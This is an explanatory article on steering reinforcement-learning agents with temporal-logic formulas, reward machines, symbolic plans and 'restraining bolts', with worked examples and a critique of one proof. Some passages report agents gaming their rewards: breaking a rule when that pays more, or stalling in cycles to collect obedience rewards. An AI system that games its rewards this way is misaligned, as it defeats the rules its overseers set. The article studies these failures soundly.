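# Instructing and constraining reinforcement-learning agents with temporal-logic rules and symbolic plans

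## How rewards, temporal logic and symbolic plans fit together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favor the actions that bring the largest total reward. A chess program can receive a reward of 1 for a win, and a walking robot can receive a reward proportional to its forward motion.

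Other wishes are harder to express as numbers. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) give the examples of a robot that should deliver coffee each time someone asks for it, and a robot that may enter a restricted area only after getting permission. Both wishes concern the order of events. Computer science has two older ways to write down such requirements. Temporal logic, which began as a language for specifying how concurrent programs should behave, has formulas for what must happen, or must never happen, in a sequence of events. Symbolic planning describes each action by what it requires and what it changes, and a planning program chains actions together to reach a goal. Researchers have joined both to reinforcement learning by turning the formula or plan into rewards, subtasks or blocked actions. The user specifies what should happen, but the agent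 still has to learn by practice which movements achieve it.

Much of this work uses the same toy world. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes an office building as a grid in which a robot moves one cell at a time in the four cardinal directions. The robot picks up coffee by reaching the coffee machine and delivers it by reaching the office. The building also contains decorations that break when the robot steps on them. Suppose one of these is a potted plant, and the task is to get coffee and then reach the office without ever stepping on the plant.

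### The learning agent

The usual mathematical model of such a world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the office in which a state is a position on a 12 by 9 grid, so there are 108 states, and a robot that moves into a wall stays where it is. "Markov" refers to the model's central assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The designer therefore has to include in the state anything from the past that matters for the future.

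A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. In an MDP, the past does not matter once the current state is known, so with discounted rewards, some optimal policy picks one fixed action in each state. Most learning algorithms search only among policies that depend on the current state alone.

"Optimal" means earning the largest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.729 if it arrives with the fourth action and about 0.39 if it arrives with the tenth. An agent that earns 1 for delivering coffee therefore has a reason to take a shorter route, even if the reward function has no separate term for speed.

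Q-learning is a standard way to find such a policy when the agent knows neither p nor r. The agent keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After every step it moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose all entries start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. When the robot first steps into the office and earns 1, the entry for that step rises to 0.5. The next time the robot makes the move before that step, the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The value of the office spreads backwards along the path in this way, one cell at a time. To keep exploring, the agent picks a random action with some small probability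 and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that this loses the convergence guarantee.

### Why the current position is not enough

Suppose the robot now gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then reaching the office, and 0 otherwise. Parac and colleagues trace a short successful run. The robot starts at cell (4, 6), moves left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6), and then goes down twice, through (4, 5), to the office at (4, 4), where it gets the reward of 1. If another robot started at (4, 6) and went straight down twice, it would get 0 because it has no coffee. But both robots would finish with the same move, from (4, 5) down to (4, 4), and a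 reward function that depends only on the old position, the action and the new position would have to give them the same reward for it.

The policy also has a problem if it depends only on the robot's position. The successful robot moved left the first time it was at (4, 6) and down the second time. A policy that always moves left at (4, 6) and right at the coffee machine would go back and forth between the two cells forever.

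Rewards that depend on the agent's history are called non-Markovian. They can arise even when the agent observes images of its environment. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) uses a game-like grid in which the agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before a door, and must avoid lava throughout. At each step the agent sees a picture of the whole grid, which shows its current position but not which items it has already visited.

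A designer could add "has coffee" to the state by hand for one errand, but would have to work out again which facts about the past matter for each new instruction. Every unnecessary fact multiplies the number of states the agent must learn about. Brafman and colleagues take the main question to be how to add as little as possible to the state while making the reward depend only on the enriched state. Their method constructs the enriched state mechanically from a formula.

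### Events and formulas

Formulas need a vocabulary of propositions, yes-or-no facts about the world. For the office task three are enough: *coffee* (the robot has just reached the coffee machine), *office* and *plant*. A labelling function connects them to the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a function L(s, a, s′) that takes one step of experience and returns the set of propositions that are true after it. The move from (4, 6) left to (3, 6) gets the label {coffee}, and most moves get the empty label { }. The labels in order form the trace. With a label for the starting cell included, the successful run above becomes

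{ }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}

Everything that follows operates on the trace, so the formula cannot take into account a fact that has no proposition. Parac and colleagues state that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward.

Linear temporal logic, LTL for short, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its original form describes infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined the version for traces that end, LTLf, which fits tasks that a robot finishes. Its operators have these meanings at an instant i of a trace:

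| Operator | Written | True at instant i when |
|---|---|---|
| next | X φ | i is not the last instant, and φ is true at i + 1 |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ is true at i or at some later instant, and φ is true at every instant from i up to that one |
| eventually | F φ | φ is true at i or at some later instant |
| always | G φ | φ is true at i and at every later instant to the end |

Nesting one "eventually" inside another specifies an order of events. F(coffee ∧ F office), where ∧ means "and", says that the robot must reach the coffee machine at some point and the office at that point or later. Earlier visits to the office are allowed. A prohibition combines "always" with "not", so G ¬plant means that the robot is never on the plant. A conditional duty combines "always" with "if". For example, G(request → F served) means that whenever someone requests coffee, the robot serves coffee at that instant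 or later. This formula is also true of a trace in which nobody requests anything. A single serving is enough to satisfy two earlier requests, so a user who wants one cup per request needs a different formula.

Some formulas change meaning when traces are finite rather than infinite. On an infinite trace, G F dock requires the robot to be at its charging dock infinitely often, and F G dock requires it to eventually stay there forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, both formulas require only that the robot be at the dock at the last instant.

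LDLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in the same paper, allows regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) inside formulas, so it can express every property of finite traces that a finite-state machine can check. For instance, it can require two events to alternate strictly from beginning to end, which LTLf cannot. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is no harder for LDLf than for LTLf in the worst case.

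### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the trace one label at a time and changes state as it goes. The whole office task, as a formula, is F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant. Four situations are worth telling apart: no coffee yet (q0), coffee but no delivery (q1), delivery complete (q2) and plant broken (q3). If each cell carries at most one mark, the complete automaton fits in a small table, with the next state in each box:

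| Current state | no event | coffee | office | plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0: no coffee yet | q0 | q1 | q0 | q3 |
| q1: has coffee | q1 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| q2: delivered | q2 | q2 | q2 | q3 |
| q3: plant broken | q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 |

Only q2 is an accepting state, meaning that the formula is true of a trace that ends there. The robot that fetched the coffee produces five labels, which take the automaton from q0 through q0, q1, q1 and q1 to q2, where the automaton accepts. The robot that went straight down produces { }, { }, {office}, and the automaton never leaves q0. If the first robot runs into the plant after its delivery, the automaton moves from q2 to q3, and no later event can make the formula true, because "always" also covers the steps after the delivery.

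Brafman and colleagues give an algorithm that builds these tables from any LTLf or LDLf formula, though the result can be very large. The algorithm first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same label. Each state is a set of pieces of the formula that still have to come true, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. A learning agent must have a single definite state at each moment, so a second step builds a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of the earlier states, which can cause a second exponential increase. For example, five pieces can make 2⁵ = 32 sets, and 32 states can make 2³² sets of states, about 4.3 billion.

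This is the worst case, and Brafman and colleagues describe the automata as manageable in most cases. Umili and colleagues, writing eight years later, likewise find them often quite small and point to translation tools that scale well. The program can also compute each next state only when the trace requires it, instead of building the full table. Another option is to write the formula about the past ("the robot is at the office now and had coffee before"). De Giacomo (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, reports that this removes one of the two exponentials with no loss in what the logic can express. However, the user has to write the formula that way from the start, because converting an existing one takes a lot of computation.

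### Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state

The automaton's current state is a summary of the past, and it contains just what the formula needs. So the designer runs the automaton alongside the environment and gives the agent both pieces of information, its cell s and the automaton state q. The combined process, the product, has the pairs (q, s) as its states. When the robot moves from s to s′, the automaton reads the new label and moves from q to q′. The transition probability is the one the environment had all along:

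p′((q, s), a, (q′, s′)) = p(s′ | s, a) if the new label takes the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

When q′ is accepting, the agent receives the reward that the user attached to the formula. In the office, the two robots' last moves can now be told apart. One robot goes from (q1, cell (4, 5)) to (q2, cell (4, 4)) and receives 1, while the other goes from (q0, cell (4, 5)) to (q0, cell (4, 4)) and receives 0. The policy can now go left at (4, 6) in q0 and down in q1. The table grows from 108 states to at most 4 × 108 = 432.

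Brafman and colleagues proved that this works for any process whose rewards attach to LTLf or LDLf formulas. They form the product of the process with one automaton per formula and show that it is equivalent to the original. Each possible transition of the original has exactly one counterpart from any matching product state, with the same probability, and matching histories earn the same rewards. This holds because a deterministic automaton reaches exactly one state after any given history, and that state is accepting exactly when the history satisfies the formula, so the pair (q, s) determines the reward. By an older result of Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original task, provided the robot runs the automaton as it acts to keep track of q.

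De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* that standard Q-learning works on the product because it is an ordinary MDP. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the formulas, as long as it receives the automaton state at each step. Their restraining bolt, a separate module that rewards an agent for satisfying formulas, depends on this reduction to an ordinary MDP.

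The theorem's guarantee is about expected reward, which an optimal policy maximizes. When actions can fail or other rewards conflict with the formula, such a policy may not satisfy the formula every time. The theorem also assumes that the labels are correct.

The timing of rewards matters too. In the basic scheme of Brafman and colleagues, the agent collects a formula's reward at every step at which the history so far satisfies it. A robot that delivers its coffee on step 4 of a ten-step episode and then stands still earns the reward seven times. If G ¬plant is the only formula, rewards start immediately, and a robot that only pushes against a wall earns as much as any other. For users who want to judge only the complete run, the same paper adds a *stop* action that ends the run, and gives each formula's reward only after the agent has stopped. This can change the best behaviour. An agent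 rewarded along the way may satisfy one formula, collect its reward, and then violate it while pursuing another, whereas an agent rewarded at the end needs as many formulas as possible to be true together.

Each rule adds an automaton, and the automata's sizes multiply, so two rules with four states each can turn the 108 cells into 1,728 combined states. Brafman and colleagues showed that if each automaton is as small as possible, the product is too, as long as the rules keep separate rewards. A user can therefore add a rule later by attaching one more automaton, without rebuilding the others.

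### Reward machines

A designer can also skip the formula and write the finite-state machine directly, with rewards attached. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a reward machine. It has a finite set of states with one starting state, a set of terminal states that end the episode, a rule that picks the next state based on the current label, and a rule for the reward. In its simple form, each arrow between states carries a condition and a numerical reward. Their machine for coffee without breakage has two ordinary states, u0 and u1. *Coffee* moves the machine from u0 to u1 with reward 0, and *office* without a breakage moves it from u1 to a terminal state with reward 1. Stepping on a decoration moves it from either state to a terminal state with reward 0.

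This machine is nearly the same as the automaton above, but the reward is attached to a transition and the episode then ends, so the robot earns its 1 only once and cannot break the plant afterwards. The designer can also control reward amounts more finely, for example by putting a small reward on the transition from u0 to u1 to encourage a robot that has completed only half of the task. In the general form, the machine outputs a reward function for each of its states instead of a number. Machines with no terminal states describe tasks that never end. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot count without limit, so it cannot base a reward on how many times the robot has ever visited a cell.

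As with the automaton, the reward depends only on the present once the agent observes both its own state and the reward machine's. Toro Icarte and colleagues also wanted the agent to learn faster. They argue that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent may as well see its structure and use the knowledge that the task has two stages.

### Planning actions and options

A symbolic plan describes the same errand as a sequence of actions. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard definition of a planning action, which has preconditions and effects. The preconditions list which propositions must be true or false before the action, and the effects list which become true or false after it. In the office example, *deliver-coffee* could require *have-coffee* to be true, then make *delivered-coffee*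 true and *have-coffee* false. Another action, *get-coffee*, makes *have-coffee* true. If the user asks for *delivered-coffee*, a planner finds that *deliver-coffee* is not yet possible, puts *get-coffee* before it, and returns the two-step plan. The order follows from the precondition, so nobody has to state it.

The planning proposition *have-coffee* stays true until something changes it, whereas the formula's *coffee* was true only at the instant when the robot reached the machine. The planning approach stores the past in such lasting propositions, while the formula approach stores it in the automaton. Illanes and colleagues therefore require the environment's own state to distinguish a robot with coffee from one without.

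Their tasks are conditions on the final state, so they cannot directly express "never". The environment's reward instead discourages steps onto the forbidden cells, with a penalty of 10 compared with 1 for an ordinary step. Without discounting, a robot that minimises its total penalty will walk over the plant whenever the clean route is more than nine steps longer. A prohibition written as G ¬plant can end up as a similar penalty if the user enforces it only through rewards, but the user can then at least inspect and change the rule and the penalty separately.

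A planning action such as *get-coffee* describes the world before and after it, but not the movements in between. An option can supply those movements. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a policy together with a set of states in which it may start and a condition that gives, for each state, the probability that it ends there. The paper's example is opening a door. The option may start where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it ends when the door is open. An option for *get-coffee* could start in any cell, follow a learned route to the machine, and end as soon as *have-coffee* is true. Illanes and colleagues use a variant that drops the starting set and adds a reward function for training the option. In their method, a plan guides the agent's choice of which option to run next.

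## The restraining bolt: extra rewards for satisfying a formula

In the *Star Wars* films, a restraining bolt is a device that limits a droid to the actions its owner wants. Four researchers at Sapienza University of Rome borrowed the name for a module that rewards an agent for satisfying formulas. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) presented the method as a way to teach an agent tasks. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues added the name and a new setting, in which an authority that did not build the agent imposes rules on it. *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the work in four pages.

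The new difficulty is that the rule may depend on facts the agent cannot perceive. The 2019 paper's example is a robot waiter at a cocktail party. The robot observes its own position and the locations of drinks, snacks and people, and it earns a reward for each delivery. Without the bolt, it learns to bring any item to any person by the shortest path. The authority wants it to serve exactly one drink and one snack to every person, and no alcohol to minors. That rule depends on each person's identity, age and what they have already received, and the robot has no sensors or memory for any of this. The bolt has its own sensors, and the paper suggests that in practice a commercial face-recognition service could supply identity and age.

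### What passes between the agent and the bolt

Formally, a bolt is a set of propositions and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each a formula and the reward for satisfying it. The bolt runs one automaton per formula. After each of the agent's actions, it checks which of its propositions are true, advances the automata, and sends the agent the rewards of all formulas that the history now satisfies, along with the current state of each automaton. In the 2018 software, the agent receives the automaton states as one integer and its own features as another. The agent adds the bolt's reward to its original one and otherwise learns as before.

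The agent never receives the propositions, the formulas or the automata's transition tables, so it cannot work out in advance how an action will change the integer and has to try the action to find out. The bolt, in turn, needs no access to the agent's features or policy. It also needs no model of how the world works, because it only tracks events that have already happened.

To plan with both sets of features, an engineer would have to specify how they relate, for example that a delivery at a certain table changes what a certain guest has received. De Giacomo and colleagues leave this description out because events in the world already affect both sets. When the robot hands over a beer, its own features and the bolt's propositions both change, and over many attempts the agent learns which of its actions tend to bring the bolt's reward. Engineers can therefore reuse a bolt with other agents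 or train an agent with several bolts, and the agent can have few sensors and a small state space.

The bolt's designer must know roughly how large the agent's original rewards are. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per delivery and has time for twenty deliveries, but the rule allows only four (one drink and one snack for each of two guests). If the bolt gives an extra reward r once, at the end of a compliant episode, the robot gets 4 + r for following the rule and 20 for ignoring it, so without discounting r must exceed 16. The paper calls the choice of scale an important issue but leaves it out of scope. Despite its name, the bolt never blocks an action, so an agent that can get more reward by breaking the rule will learn to break it.

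### The theorem and its proof

The 2019 paper's main theorem reduces learning with a bolt to ordinary reinforcement learning on an MDP whose states are pairs (q, s), where q is the states of all the automata and s is the agent's features. An optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem of maximizing the expected total of both kinds of reward.

The proof begins with a process whose states are pairs (s, ℓ), where ℓ gives the truth values of the bolt's propositions. It assumes that the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, with probability P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a). The paper treats this as a mild assumption because one can always add further facts to ℓ. The rewards still depend on the history, so the proof then applies the product construction of Brafman and colleagues. This gives an MDP with states (q, s, ℓ), where the reward for a step is the agent's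 original reward plus the rᵢ of every automaton that has reached an accepting state.

In this larger MDP a policy could look at ℓ, which the real agent cannot do. The proof therefore restricts policies to those that choose an action from q and s alone. It remains to show that nothing depends on ℓ, so that ℓ can drop out of the state altogether. Here the proof uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state under a policy (its expected return) through the values of the states that may follow:

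v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [ R(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states, and a is the action the policy picks. The reward R does not involve ℓ. The authors then observe that the automaton's next state q′ follows from q and the new label ℓ′, without the old ℓ. From this they conclude that

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

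After this replacement, ℓ no longer appears on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the value does not depend on ℓ. Summing over ℓ′ gives the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP with states (q, s), which completes the proof.

The observation about q′ is not enough to justify the replacement. The probability on the left is the product of P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a), which describes how the world changes, and a factor that is 1 if ℓ′ takes the automaton from q to q′ and 0 otherwise. The observation removes ℓ only from the second factor. The first still depends on ℓ, as the proof assumes. The step is valid if knowing ℓ would not help predict what comes next once the agent's features and the automaton state are known.

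### A guest whose age the robot cannot see

A small example, made up to test this step and not one of the paper's own, shows what can happen otherwise. A single guest arrives on the robot's first move. In each episode the guest is an adult with probability 1/2 and a minor with probability 1/2. Adults must get wine and minors juice. The robot serves one drink, which ends the episode, and the bolt pays 1 if

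F((adult ∧ wine) ∨ (¬adult ∧ juice))

is true, where *wine* and *juice* hold at the moment of serving and ∨ means "or". The automaton has two states, "not yet satisfied" and "satisfied", and it stays in the first until the robot serves a drink. So when the robot has to choose, it sees the same s and the same q whether the guest is 17 or 70.

If the robot serves wine with probability p, it complies with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. No policy that relies only on q and s can do better, and a longer memory would not help, since nothing in the robot's past depends on the guest's age. A policy that could see the age would comply every time. The value of "always serve wine" is 1 if the guest is an adult and 0 if not, so it depends on ℓ, a dependence the proof rules out. The robot still learns the best policy available to it, but that policy breaks the rule in half of all episodes.

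Small changes to the scene fix this. Suppose there are two guests, an adult who always sits by the window and a minor who always sits by the door. The robot observes its own position, so it can learn to serve wine by the window and juice by the door without any notion of age.

The wording of the formula can also help, because two formulas that are equivalent in practice can give the agent different amounts of information. The rule "either an adult arrives and wine follows, or a minor arrives and juice follows" is equivalent to the first formula on every episode that can occur here. However, its automaton has to record who arrived, and the agent receives the automaton's state, so it can comply every time. In this version the state reveals the proposition the agent needs, although De Giacomo and colleagues write that the automaton state does not reveal the propositions.

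The agent can also miss the best available policy. Suppose the robot serves three drinks to the same guest and observes how many it has served, and the bolt gives a reward of 1 each time the latest drink is right. A robot with a memory can serve wine first, learn the guest's age from the bolt's response, and get the other two drinks right, averaging 2.5 correct drinks. The automaton only records whether the latest drink was right. A robot that relies only on q and s can serve wine first, then repeat wine after a success or switch to juice after a failure. Its second drink is always right, so before the third drink it sees the same q for an adult and a minor and has to guess. It averages 2 correct drinks, and no other policy based only on q and s does better. The 2019 paper defines a solution as the best policy among those that may use the whole sequence of past (q, s) pairs, so the theorem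 fails as stated in this case.

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general form of the missing condition, for agents that see only part of their environment and use a reward machine as memory. The paper calls a reward machine perfect for an environment if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history would. It proves that with a perfect machine, the best policy based on observation and machine state is optimal overall. The single-drink case meets this condition because the robot's history contains no clue, while the three-drink case violates it.

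Toro Icarte and colleagues also show why a machine built only to compute rewards may fall short. In their example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine that gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie needs only one state to compute every reward correctly, but it doesn't help the agent remember where the cookie might be. The perfect machine, which does help with this, needs four states. A bolt's automaton is built from the formula alone, so it has the same limitation as the one-state machine unless the formula happens to require tracking what the agent needs to remember.

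*Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) requires that a summary treat two histories as the same state only if every action has the same consequences after both. An automaton uses a different test, merging two histories when the formula no longer distinguishes them. According to *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), whether a reward machine is perfect also depends on the labelling function, so the choice of propositions matters as much as the rule.

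The 2018 version of the paper acknowledges part of the problem, that ignoring the bolt's propositions may discard policies with a better reward. It replies that those policies would require a different agent, one that can observe the propositions. Yet it also says that an optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the formulas, and the single-drink robot is a counterexample.

### Breakout, Sapientino, the cocktail party and Minecraft

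The agents in the 2018 and 2019 experiments learned in simulation. A simulator computed the state of the world, and the bolt ran as a separate program. The agents used n-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that adds up the rewards from n actual steps (here 100) and estimates the rest. The discount factor was 0.999 and the agents explored with probability 0.2, though the researchers report that the trend did not depend on these settings.

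In the video game Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The bolt's rule requires the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Sapientino is an educational game for children aged five to eight, in which a small robot moves on a grid of 5 by 7 cells and beeps to mark a visit. The grid has seven colours with three cells each. One rule requires visits to two cells of every colour, with the colours in a fixed order, and a harder rule requires visits to all three. Part of the formula reads ¬beep U (colour1 ∧ beep), which means that the robot's first beep must be on a cell of the first colour. Other parts forbid a second beep on the same cell. The Minecraft scenario is a simplified grid version of the game with ten tasks, such as fetching a resource and then using a tool.

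| Task | Agent observes | Bolt observes | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks, paddle moves and fires | paddle position, ball position and direction | each brick | 5 minutes | columns finished in order |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks, paddle only moves | same | each brick | 1 hour | columns finished in order |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour, robot moves in four directions | position | beep, colour of cell | 3 minutes | 14 correct visits |
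| Sapientino, three cells per colour, robot turns and drives | position and heading | beep, colour of cell | 1 hour | 21 correct visits |
| Cocktail party, two guests | position, items, people | identity, age, items received | 3 minutes | 4 correct servings |
| Minecraft, both kinds of robot | as in Sapientino | events of the ten tasks | 5 and 15 minutes | 10 tasks |

The Minecraft times come from the 2018 version; the 2019 paper mentions the scenario but omits the results. Scores of 14 and 21 are the highest possible for seven colours, and 4 is the highest possible for two guests who each get a drink and a snack. The waiter reached a compliant policy after about one minute. The Minecraft robots are the Sapientino robots with a different bolt and different actions. Their features and learning algorithm are the same, which supports the claim that the parts are interchangeable.

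Part of the speed comes from reward shaping, which gives the agent small rewards for progress. The 2018 version describes how to derive these rewards from the automaton. Each automaton state q gets a potential Φ(q), which is higher when q is fewer transitions from an accepting state, and each step earns the extra reward γΦ(q′) − Φ(q). Suppose two successive states have potentials 0 and 5, and γ = 0.999. The extra reward is then 4.995 for the step forward, −5 for the step back, and −0.005 for each step spent waiting in the second state. A step forward followed directly by a step back is worth 4.995 − 0.999 × 5 = 0, so the agent cannot gain extra reward by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell had earlier proved that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

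These results show that an agent can learn to obey rules about things it cannot see, but they give little evidence of how reliably it does so. De Giacomo and colleagues set the time limit of each experiment so that training always found a compliant policy, though not always an optimal one. The scores are for the best policy found so far, measured with exploration switched off. Both choices prevent the results from showing a failure rate.

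The setups also mostly supply the information that the theorem requires. The cocktail guests sit in predefined positions, so the robot's position can stand in for identity and age, as the seats did in the wine example. In Sapientino, position determines colour as long as the colours stay in place. In Breakout, however, whether the ball bounces at a given point depends on whether a brick is still there, which can't be determined from the ball's position and the number of finished columns. The agent still learned a compliant policy, so the condition is not necessary for success in practice, but the proof does not cover cases that don't meet it.

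### Why a bolt does not guarantee obedience

De Giacomo and colleagues state in their conclusion that they do not guarantee compliance during or after training. During training, the agent has to try forbidden things to learn that they do not bring more reward. Even after training, it may not comply, because the authority can write any formula over any features, including one that the agent has no means to satisfy. As they put it, "You can't teach pigs to fly". Elsewhere in the paper they write that with enough training the policy will, in general, satisfy the rules. The more cautious statement fits the theory better, since the theorem concerns only expected reward.

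The paper does describe how a trained policy could be checked with model checking, which automatically searches all possible behaviours of a model for one that violates a formula. The designer would have to describe how the agent's actions affect the bolt's propositions, which requires an explicit link between the agent's features and the bolt's. Learning works without this link, which is the bolt's main convenience, so a user who wants formal assurance has to do the modelling work that the bolt was meant to avoid.

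### Passing a skill from one agent to another

Because a bolt does not depend on the agent's features, it can transfer a task from one kind of agent to another. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) applies this to imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour. The usual approach estimates a numerical reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, but many functions would, including one that is zero everywhere. It also normally requires the expert and the learner to share the same states and actions.

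In the bolt version, the expert acts while the bolt's sensors record traces of propositions. The expert can tell good runs from bad ones but cannot state the rule behind them. A program then looks for an automaton that accepts all the good traces and none of the bad ones, and this automaton goes into the bolt of a second agent, the learner. The learner never sees the expert's states or actions.

The researchers used Angluin's L\* algorithm to find the automaton. L\* learns by querying a teacher about whether particular traces are good and, from time to time, whether its current automaton is correct. Nobody knows the answers here, so a program answers from the recorded data. It labels a trace bad only if the data contain it as a bad example. It accepts an automaton that classifies all recorded traces correctly, and otherwise returns a trace that the automaton misclassifies. L\* proposes small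 automata first, which the researchers expect to generalise better.

These answers make the method permissive, since the program classifies every trace as good unless the data mark it as bad. This is reasonable for a task with a clear goal but risky for a prohibition, because the program can accept a violation that never occurs in the recorded runs. The paper identifies having enough good and bad traces as the crucial requirement.

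In each of three games, the expert played an easy variant and the learner a hard one. In Breakout, the expert's paddle fired bullets, while the learner had to play the normal game with a ball. In Sapientino, the expert moved in four directions, while the learner had to turn and drive. In Minecraft, the expert could teleport to a resource or tool, while the learner had to travel there across the grid. The learner acquired the task in all three games, although the paper gives no learning curves and reports only that they resemble those of 2019. The researchers labelled the expert's traces with a formula fixed in advance and judged the learner by the same formula. This tests the transfer well, but it does not show how the method performs when the expert labels some runs wrongly.

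### Bolts with cameras, and bolts that limit actions

The original bolt reads its propositions without error. In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead used image classifiers that give each proposition a probability, and they trained agents that also learn from images. Their bolt treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5, but subtracts a penalty from the reward if the probability is not above 0.9. On a 6 by 6 grid, the agents followed all four rules, such as staying on the edge or visiting one corner exactly once, as judged by the researchers' own inspection. One rule allowed a detour through either of two corners. The classifier for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, and the agent learned to use the top-right corner, so the classifier's weakness in effect narrowed the rule. In Breakout, the agent had not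 learned to clear the left column after 2.8 million frames.

Varricchione, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues reused the cocktail party example in *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (2023). They state that the original bolts give no safety guarantees because they change only the agent's reward. Their version keeps the separate propositions but uses formulas about the past to decide which actions the agent may take, much as a shield does. For example, the robot may serve food only to guests it has never served food before. In their comparison, the robot could converge faster with the new bolt than with the original, which fits the idea that an agent learns sooner if it doesn't try useless actions. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) kept the reward signal but reversed its sign, so that the agent is penalized for violations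 instead of rewarded for compliance.

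## Penalties for breaking norms: the merchant and Pac-Man experiments

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan of TU Wien reversed the sign of the bolt's reward because they wanted agents to follow norms, which are the legal, social and ethical rules about what someone must, must not or may do. When someone breaks a norm, other norms determine what they should do next. Many norms also apply only under certain conditions, which is a problem for a bolt that rewards obedience.

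### Why paying for obedience makes an agent stall

Robohub's plain-language account of the research, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. This rule is written G(pedestrians → stop), and a car on an empty road satisfies it at every step. The original bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues would therefore reward the car for each moment without pedestrians, so the car could collect more reward by taking longer.

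Neufeld and colleagues observed this in a game where a travelling merchant crosses a grid from its home to a market. The merchant earns points for extracting wood from trees and ore from rocks, and for unloading them at the market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight, give up its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in these experiments. Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight. When a restraining bolt rewarded it for obeying norms, it got stuck in cycles.

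The 2024 paper uses a small map to show that a better choice of reward may not help. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for selling one. The norm forbids extracting wood, and the bolt pays r for each step on which the merchant complies. After 15 failed escapes, the merchant loses 50 points and the episode ends. The paper compares three policies:

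| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Obey: sell only ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey: sell ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall: keep trying to escape | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

With γ = 0.9, obeying beats disobeying only if r is above 103.1 and beats stalling only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r makes obeying the best option. A different γ might allow one, but the designer may already have tuned γ for the merchant's main task.

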